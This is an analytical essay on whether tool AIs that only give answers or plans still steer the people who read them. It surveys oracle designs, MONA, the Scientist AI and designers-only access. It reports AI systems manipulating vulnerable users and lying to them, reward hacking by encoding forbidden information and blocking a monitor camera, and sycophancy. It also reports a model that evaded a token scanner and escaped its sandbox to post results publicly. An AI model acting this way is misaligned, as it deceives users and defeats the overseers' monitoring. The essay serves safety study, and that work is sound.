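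If designers score the person's happiness, Yudkowsky argued, the scoring will push the program toward convincing the person to take drugs. Designers could require a report to do well on all three counts, which would rule out each of these examples. But they would still have to define a good result precisely enough for a program to use, and Yudkowsky thought this was most of the difficulty. The examples also assume that the program predicts how the person will react, and readers at the time disagreed about whether a tool would do that unless someone programmed it to.

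### Armstrong's argument about plans nobody stops

Armstrong assumed a superintelligent tool whose only objectives are the ones people give it. Asked to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone alongside curing every disease, and people would choose the cure. He thought that even a list full of plagues and lobotomies would be useful, since people could see what had gone wrong, adjust the program and ask again. But a real plan would consist of steps like running some algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no step labeled "kill all humans", so people would have to rely on the tool's summary to know where the plan led.

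The program therefore needs a rule for choosing summaries, and Armstrong argued that a bad rule would be as dangerous as an agent. Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Then a plan to rewire everyone's mind so that they agree would score very well, and the program could describe it as a plan to cure all humans "and give them each a pony". If designers instead defined a good summary without mentioning anyone's reaction, the program would sacrifice whatever they forgot to include, such as human autonomy, for a higher score. People couldn't compare several summaries and pick the best either, because they wouldn't know what each one was summarizing. Armstrong thought spot checks would help, but not much.

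Armstrong then considered a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. An agent could carry it out, but people following it would get suspicious after a death or two and stop, so it would achieve nothing and a tool wouldn't propose it. He concluded that a tool can only propose plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. He wrote that such plans have to be "ultimately seductive to the human race".

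Armstrong's argument applies even if the program doesn't score what happens when people are shown its report. The program only needs to predict what will happen if people *begin* a plan, without assuming that they will finish it. Any sensible planner does this. A good architect, for example, won't propose a renovation that the client will abandon halfway. Designers therefore can't avoid the argument just by having the program ignore how people react to the report.

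However, people also don't want to stop plans that are going well. A vaccination campaign passes Armstrong's test as easily as a disguised massacre does, and he doesn't show that the massacre would rank higher. The reader who first brought up people's judgment argued similarly in the comments that if a program predicts people will refuse to kill everyone, it won't suggest that plan, because the plan wouldn't work. Taking people's reactions into account might therefore make the plans more reasonable.

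This is the best reply to Armstrong, but it has a limit. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate plans are openly harmful, 10 are harmful but disguised, and 30 are good. A plan drawn at random is harmful 70 percent of the time. If the program drops every plan that people would refuse or abandon, 40 plans remain and 10 of them, or 25 percent, are harmful. That is a big improvement, but people would not recognize any of the remaining harmful plans as harmful. If those plans also tend to score higher than the good ones, say because they skip burdensome steps that people would have insisted on, the ranking will put them at the top, which is how the town ends up with its stone bridge.

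Another commenter objected that Armstrong was picturing an opaque machine, while Karnofsky seemed to have in mind a weaker one whose reasoning people could inspect. Inspecting the reasoning gives people a chance to find the disguised plans before they start carrying them out.

### Plans that bring people back

Armstrong also argued that a tool's plans would tend to use the tool itself. The tool plans with all the resources people have, and one of these is a superintelligent AI. Plans to build another AI with suitable goals, or to remove the limits on the tool, would therefore score very well. Even if designers could exclude these, a plan would generally work better with the tool overseeing it, so the ranking would favour plans that keep people coming back for advice.

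This can happen even if the program doesn't predict how anyone will react to its report. In the warehouse example, the fastest plans happened to leave the company dependent on the system. Armstrong gives a reason to expect this for nearly any goal, which is that a plan can achieve more if the people following it can consult a very capable adviser. Coming back for advice is fine in itself, as when a driver who has missed a turn checks the map again. It becomes a problem when people can no longer manage without the advice and can't tell whether it is any good.

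Armstrong's last worry was about plans that people are sure to refuse. To find the expected value of *U* given that people carry out a plan, a program would ordinarily divide by the probability that they do. If they are certain not to, that probability is zero and the expected value is undefined. Armstrong feared that the program could then attach any description at all to such a plan. He also imagined a program that keeps revising its list in response to how people will react to it, until it settles on a single item so seductive that they feel compelled to take it. He added that this might not happen. Overall, he thought a tool seemed slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

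### Training on approval

In 2012 these were thought experiments about rules that someone would have to write. Developers now train language models in a way that can make people's reactions count without such a rule. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. If the reward is a user's thumbs-up, which is a reaction to the response, training favors the kinds of responses that have pleased users, and the model doesn't have to calculate how people will react.

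Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four settings.

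| Setting | What tends to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a desire to, e.g., use drugs or steal | Encourage the user, and even give advice on how to do it |
| Help with a booking that fails | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
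| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 percent could be won over by harmful replies. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and to treat everyone else properly. The researchers report the same result when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

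Being a small minority protects vulnerable users from harmful replies only if the model can't identify them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while a good reply earns the reverse. A model that gives everyone good replies averages 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful replies averages −0.96. A model that can identify the vulnerable users and gives harmful replies only to them averages 1.

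This also made the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change after training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Second, they had another language model read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of learning to lie about the booking, the model learned to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by asking about the weather in New York.

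The booking result bears on the argument, made in reply to Armstrong, that anticipating refusal removes bad plans. The second model in effect refused bad conversations, and this did eliminate the open lie, but a subtler behaviour that the second model was worse at recognizing took its place. One setting can't show that this always happens, but we would expect it from the arithmetic about disguised plans.

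The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of users are vulnerable. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on feedback from human raters can lead a model to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

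The experiments provide much less evidence about planning. The most relevant is the advice setting, where the model made users more likely to do something harmful, because users who did it and enjoyed it gave better ratings later. The model was steering through a person's actions, but only over a two-step conversation. In conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. The model also didn't have to search through plans to learn this behaviour, since training could find it by sampling responses at random and reinforcing the ones users liked.

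There is some evidence that the trained models reasoned about manipulation. When the researchers let one write out its thoughts before replying, it quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. But they caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. They found that the reasoning consistently justified whatever training had rewarded.

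### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, something similar happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

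OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift worse. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the ratings from the other changes. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the simulated experiments, but better evidence that the problem can get past a company's checks and reach the public.

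Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to get.

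The episode shows that approval can change which answers a system gives. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was planning anything, and OpenAI doesn't describe the model looking for ways to bring about some result in users' lives. OpenAI also gives no figures on what people did after reading the flattery, so we can't tell from its account how much the answers changed their behavior.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release over behaviour even when users liked the model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

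The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a reaction to what the model says, and a system could raise it by changing what satisfies people. Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve, but their own attempts at such training hadn't worked well enough to test this.

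## Can people's reactions be kept out of the choice?

If a program's score never depends on how people react to its answers, the program can't raise its score by choosing answers for their effect on readers. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, but most work better for predictions than for plans.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pessimistically assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximizes its reward. They also assume that at least one of the answers it could print would get people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would print that answer. If people always switched it off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would have no reason to be useful either.

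One proposed solution is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle gives its answer, there is a small, random chance that the answer is hidden from everyone. If it is hidden, an automatic system later compares it with what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

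Take the sound bank that fails because a newspaper predicts it will. Suppose the bank has a 2 percent chance of running out of cash by Friday, and people ask the oracle for that chance. If they read "2 percent", nothing changes, but if they read "100 percent", they panic and the bank certainly fails. The judge scores the oracle's answer as −(*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the answer and *F* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The system hides 1 percent of answers.

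| Answer | Expected score if people read every answer and the judge scores them all | Expected score for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | −0.0196 | −0.000196 |
| 100 percent | 0 | −0.0098 |

An ordinary oracle scores best by predicting the failure that its prediction will cause. The counterfactual oracle scores best by answering 2 percent, because it is scored only when its answer is hidden and so causes no panic. The 1 percent chance of hiding multiplies both figures in the last column, so even a one-in-a-million chance would give the same ranking. The chance does affect how fast the oracle learns, because it learns from only one question in a hundred.

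Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Hidden predictions had no effect on a company. A published prediction changed the company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. As training went on, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

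That error comes with the design, and it may be worth accepting. The only published figure that would come true for this company is 10.5, which is 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5. An oracle trained on published predictions would therefore learn to predict 10.5, and publishing that prediction would raise the company's profit by three quarters. People also want some predictions to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that if we ask an oracle about future risks, we hope its warnings will prevent what they describe. It also proposes a version that hides answers only inside the model the oracle plans with, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

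The design works only if the judge is immune to manipulation and people do not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Extending the method to plans is much harder because a hidden plan has no results to score, whereas a hidden forecast still turns out right or wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke encounter this problem in medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. To score a hidden plan, people would have to let a machine carry it out without anyone having read it, which would make the system an agent one time in a hundred.

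People could instead write the plans themselves and ask the oracle to predict how each would turn out. When the system hid the predictions, they would pick a plan at random and carry it out to give the judge something to score. A company might accept this for reorganizing a warehouse, but surely not for anything irreversible. Like Karnofsky's two-line program of 2011, this method also needs a person to think of the action first.

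### Answers from a fixed list

The other design in the same paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts which answers the oracle can give. People list answers that they are confident could not lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no, which leaves little room for persuasion.

A list of eight answers allows at most three bits of selection per question, compared with about ten for picking the best of 1,000 plans. If people treat an answer the same way however the system chose it, the oracle can make any outcome at most eight times as likely as a random pick from the same list would. That is a low limit for a persuasive superintelligence, but it doesn't make a list with a disastrous answer safe. If exactly one of the eight answers leads to some disaster, the oracle can raise the risk from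 12.5 percent to 100 percent by choosing that answer.

The list also doesn't keep people's reactions out of the score. Suppose the oracle is asked which of eight companies' shares will do best next week. Naming a company may lead investors to buy its shares, and the oracle's reward depends on how the shares perform afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

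The ceiling also covers only one question at a time. Ten questions with eight possible answers each have about a billion possible sequences of answers, and a sequence can be dangerous even if every answer in it is safe. To prevent this, the oracle's reward must depend only on the current question. Using several oracles brings the problem back. Suppose people think messages of up to five bits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit message. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The best questions are therefore ones that people can split into small parts and check one part at a time.

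For plans, a fixed list of options works better than hiding the answers. People could list eight research projects, fund the oracle's pick and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its pick turns out than the random one. Choosing one of eight conveys three bits, but those bits measure only the final choice. If a program searched thousands of projects to produce the list, the list also reflects all the selection made in that search. The top ten warehouse plans were a short list too, and six of them would have left the company dependent.

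### Tracing the path through the reader

Hiding an answer works because it breaks a chain of causes that runs from the answer, through its readers, to the score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a general test for such chains. It uses a causal influence diagram, where one node is the system's decision, one or more nodes are its utility (here, the score), and the rest are other things in the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through *X*, to the utility. Informally, the system has this incentive if it could change its expected score by choosing its decision purely for the effect on *X*.

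Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and earns a reward when the user clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The program can therefore gain clicks by changing opinions. It may, for example, show posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users might be easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward.

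For a system that gives plans to the warehouse company, the diagram depends on which way it scores them:

- **Scoring the showing:** displayed plan → managers' opinion of it → whether they carry it out → warehouse speed → score.
- **Scoring the plan:** displayed plan → speed predicted by a fixed model of the warehouse → score. The displayed plan still affects the managers' opinion, what they carry out and the real speed of the warehouse, but no arrow leads from any of these to the score.

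In the first diagram, the managers' opinion lies on the path to the score, so the system may have an incentive to influence it. In the second, the opinion is not on that path, so the system has no such incentive.

The test is more reliable when it finds no path, because then there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If it finds one, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the diagram can't show whether the real numbers do or how strong the incentive would be. The test also can't help if people draw the arrows wrongly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model of the user must predict what the original user would click on, without reflecting the effects of earlier posts. The warehouse model could fail in a similar way. Suppose programmers train it on written descriptions of past plans, and managers had put more effort into plans that sounded good. The model would then predict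 higher speeds for attractive descriptions, so the managers' reactions would again affect the score even though the diagram has no arrow for them.

The analysis also assumes that the system maximizes the score in the diagram. Yudkowsky's main worry about trained systems was that they would instead pursue something that had correlated with the score during training, and a diagram of the intended score can't rule that out.

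### Approval of one step at a time

A different approach is to count one reaction in the score and exclude everything that happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this approach at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to act now in ways that make a high reward easier to get later. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be in the future. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing the results.

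In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

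Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. One application came from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the summary described them as leaving very little disposable income. The decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and the monitor imposed almost no penalties. When the researchers switched the nationality labels on other applications, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

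There is only weak evidence that the monitor taught the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used tone instead. The researchers think earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

The same pattern appeared in a programming task, where the model wrote ten tests and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored worse on its own tests but better on tests it had not written.

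The third experiment used a grid world in which a program is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures for a neural network version. After ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. They come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication.

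MONA protects against such tricks only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of a loan summary on how good a decision a frozen model made after reading it. The tone trick came back, because the summary was again scored by its effect on its reader, which was now the frozen model. They suggest that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the signal in the summary and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders bet that way.

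In practice, developers would probably have to train another model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the grid world and saw no cheating in the best run, but the program did what it should only 11.9 percent of the time. The runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

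MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to impress the overseer during evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix flattery within a single reply, so it probably wouldn't have prevented most of what went wrong with GPT-4o. It should help more with the behavior Williams and colleagues found in their advice setting, where the model got better ratings later from users who had followed harmful advice and enjoyed it.

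A tool AI that prints a complete plan is a more basic problem for MONA, because the whole plan is a single step. MONA has no later rewards to cut off, and the overseer has to judge everything in the plan at once. Designers could have the system propose one small action at a time instead, but this would lower the quality somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, and a program trained with MONA would have had trouble learning to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and correct most cheating.

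### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI that Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025 is meant to avoid the problem by learning from a fixed set of data, with no reward in training for what happens in the world. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the system would still affect the world through the people who use its answers. If several predictions would each come true once published, a predictor could give any of them and still be accurate.

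The 2025 proposal deals with this by asking counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer immediately. Nobody has to delete the answer, but the imagined situation has to be consistent with the data. If the data rule it out, any answer counts as correct. Armstrong raised the same problem in 2012 about plans that people are certain to refuse. The proposal also has a second copy of the system check whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm.

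More importantly for tool AI, it also concedes that asking the system for action plans could bring back the dangers of agents, because picking the most probable plans might work much like maximizing a reward.

Some critics of the proposal asked whether truthful answers could still steer the world if people acted on them directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this by separating the system into a Predictor, which only estimates probabilities, and surrounding code called the Scaffold, which decides what to do with the estimates. The paper calls the Predictor "disinterested" because its training ignores the consequences of using its predictions. The proposal even bars developers from choosing between two versions of the Predictor based on which did better after release.

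The training data also separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026), which recommends the design, gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor estimates whether the claim is true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the people it reads about and their goals.

The Predictor can still estimate what would follow from publishing each possible answer. In the bank example, both "2 percent" and "100 percent" would come true if published. The Scaffold has to choose between them, using "explicit, audited criteria" that favor the safer one. Here that is obviously 2 percent. But consider an election in which whichever candidate the forecast puts ahead attracts enough donors to win. Either forecast would be accurate, so the criteria in the Scaffold decide the election. The design makes this choice visible,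 which is a real improvement over leaving it to an opaque predictor, but someone still has to make it. (The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. It does so if publishing the answer, compared with staying silent, would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.)

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with this safeguard, would make some serious harm too likely. The bound has the form

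chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group all possible Predictors by how far each falls short of the ideal probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, for example, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many wrong safety estimates that all fit together, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the values of *R* and *C* would depend on the real system, and the paper gives only requirements for processing the data, not a finished algorithm.

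Even if the bound holds, it addresses only part of the critics' question. It covers harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, but the paper explicitly leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* says the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people. This may well be true, but people can act on an answer whatever the Predictor's reason for giving it.

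### Side effects of the plan itself

If the warehouse company asked a predictor with no stake in the choice how fast each plan would be, and the answers were accurate, plans that create dependence would still rank near the top.

The causal diagram has an arrow from the plan to dependence but none from dependence to the score, so the test correctly finds no incentive to make the company dependent. Everitt and colleagues say that such incentives "do not consider side-effects", and that every optimal decision may push some variable in a particular direction even though that variable doesn't affect the utility.

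Keeping people's reactions out of the score can even make side effects worse. A program that scores only the plans would choose the stone bridge for the town, along with the two-year road closure that people there hate.

Managers who think of dependence can ask about it and give lower ratings to plans that would lead to it. The Scaffold can also block those plans if someone has listed dependence among the harms it checks for.

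## What does restricting the system to its designers change?

The warehouse company avoids a plan that creates dependence only if someone thinks to ask about dependence, so it matters a lot who asks the questions and reads the answers. Designers-only access, which lets only the people who built the system use it, changes *r*, the chance that a reader carries out a plan after seeing it, because it changes who reads the plans. It doesn't change *q*, the chance that the program shows a particular plan in answer to a given request, unless the designers also change the program.

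### Why designers might be safer users

The most obvious benefit is fewer malicious users. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a powerful planner to do serious harm. A million members of the public would include about ten such people, while a team of 200 designers would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. This estimate treats designers as a random sample. In practice, companies vet their staff, which lowers the risk, but spies have a reason to apply, which raises it. The benefit is large if Karnofsky was right that the main danger comes from the user.

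Designers may also interpret the system's answers better than most people, because they know what data it had, what its scoring rule leaves out and where it has failed before. But their expertise is in the system, and a warehouse manager may still know more about warehouses.

Unlike ordinary users, designers can alter the system when its output looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited group of staff could use under monitoring. The model did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. On one task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its login token, it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while the program was running.

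OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can end it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones minor. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion several weeks later. This is the company's own account, and OpenAI didn't report how many incidents there were. But the account shows staff finding a problem and repairing the system before many people depended on it.

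Restriction also limits how many people act on the same bad answer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that navigation software can make traffic in an area much worse, because it picks the best route for each driver separately and many drivers follow its directions. If only the programmers used the software, it would hardly affect traffic.

### Karnofsky's condition

Karnofsky called the tool safe on the condition that its user is well-meaning and accepts "checks and balances" from other people. Restricting access to the designers doesn't by itself meet this condition, because people can build a planner without being well-meaning or accepting checks from others.

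His own forecast makes the willingness to accept checks especially important. He told Tallinn that turning on such a system a day before anyone else could be a decisive advantage, because its owner could quickly develop superweapons and stop rival projects. He added that the first reckless and unethical person to turn one on would probably win. If so, restricting the system to its designers would keep out other dangerous users but leave everyone at the designers' mercy. Once the designers had that advantage, nobody could force them to accept checks, so the checks would have to be in place beforehand.

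The condition is also mostly about motives, and hidden steering doesn't require bad ones. A kind manager who asks for the fastest warehouse plan gets the same top ten plans as a greedy one. Checks by other people could still help, since several readers may notice what one misses. If three people each miss a hidden problem half the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But designers who built the system together probably share assumptions about it, and if they all miss the same problems, having three of them check is no better than having one.

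### A few readers can have large effects

Designers turn answers into code, experiments and new AI systems that other people use. This weakens the argument that restricting access limits the damage from a bad answer.

Suppose a system produces a bad rule for dosing insulin. If a million people with diabetes read it and 1 percent follow it, it affects about 10,000 of them. Now suppose only designers see the rule, and they are harder to fool, with a 0.2 percent chance of accepting it. If they do, they build it into insulin pumps for the same million people. The average number of people affected falls from 10,000 to 2,000, but the rule now affects either nobody or all million, so the worst case is a hundred times as bad.

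The 10,000 people who followed the public advice would also have complained. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public release produces user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, none of which a company gets from a system it uses only internally. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update only after the public had used it. Restricting the update to its designers would have spared the public its flattery, but might also have left the fault in place longer.

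An answer can also spread without anyone else gaining access to the system that produced it. OpenAI tested its long-running model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a hole in its isolated test environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The leak happened because the model could act, but the method would have spread in the same way if a researcher had published it deliberately.

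Internal users often have a more dangerous version of the system. Kwon and Casper write that companies internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a system change experimental code or start training runs. An employee with the right permissions could redirect such a system toward harmful ends. A company has far fewer potential wrongdoers than the general public, but each could do more harm.

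Being able to alter the system also creates a risk. If designers keep altering the planner until its plan looks good, each new try is another chance for a bad plan to get through, as it was for the company that kept drawing warehouse plans until one passed its check. The risk is smaller if they fix the cause of a problem instead of just making the plan look better, as OpenAI did when it improved its model's memory for instructions.

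### Asking the system to improve itself

Tallinn expected developers to ask a tool AI how to improve its own code. He suggested to Karnofsky on 25 May 2011 that this would be "by far the lowest hanging fruit" for a developer unconcerned about safety. He had earlier compared it to programmers using a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, to build its next version.

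Karnofsky replied that he would ask for medical advances and superweapons first. He also doubted that the system could tell whether a change had improved its predictions in every domain, because human intelligence took millions of years of trial and error. Yet on 21 June he said he would bet that development teams would ask an early AGI for ways to improve itself and then consider its suggestions, as drivers consider a suggested route. So he and Tallinn largely agreed about what developers would do. Karnofsky thought this was safe because people would still make the decision.

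But accepting a change to the planner has unusually lasting effects, because it affects *q* for every later request, including requests for further improvements. A bad warehouse plan, by comparison, affects one company. If each accepted change has a 2 percent chance of introducing a flaw that nobody later finds, the chance of at least one such flaw after 30 changes is about 45 percent.

Developers now rely on their models for much of this work. The most detailed figures are Anthropic's own measurements, published in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. Karnofsky was among those who gave feedback on it. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost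 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff used chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors. This is close to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, since the system suggested code and a person acted on it. Output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it. The models also improved over this period, so removing the copying step can't explain the whole increase, but the pattern fits the argument that people who remove the human step will outpace those who keep it.

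People at Anthropic still mostly decide what to work on. In one project, the company asked Claude agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

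Anthropic also tested whether Claude could advise researchers on what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. This judge rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

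These figures support asking the model for a second opinion more than they support following it every time. Assuming every decision mattered equally and the judge was always right, a researcher who always took the model's advice would come out ahead only if more than about two-thirds of decisions were ones where the researcher had gone wrong. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might favor suggestions that resemble its own.

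### Pressure to spend less time deciding

Tallinn also thought that groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to minimize the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think it was very relevant, because he expected one group to get so far ahead that it would have no serious competitors. Tallinn's assumption that groups would compete looks better so far, since several companies are developing similar systems at about the same time.

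*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this pressure with Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a team spends ten days on each round of research, five waiting for the system's answer and five discussing what to do with it. If the answer became instant, each round would still take five days, so the team could work at most twice as fast. If the team also cut its discussion to one day, it could work ten times as fast. A team therefore gains more from cutting deliberation as the system gets faster.

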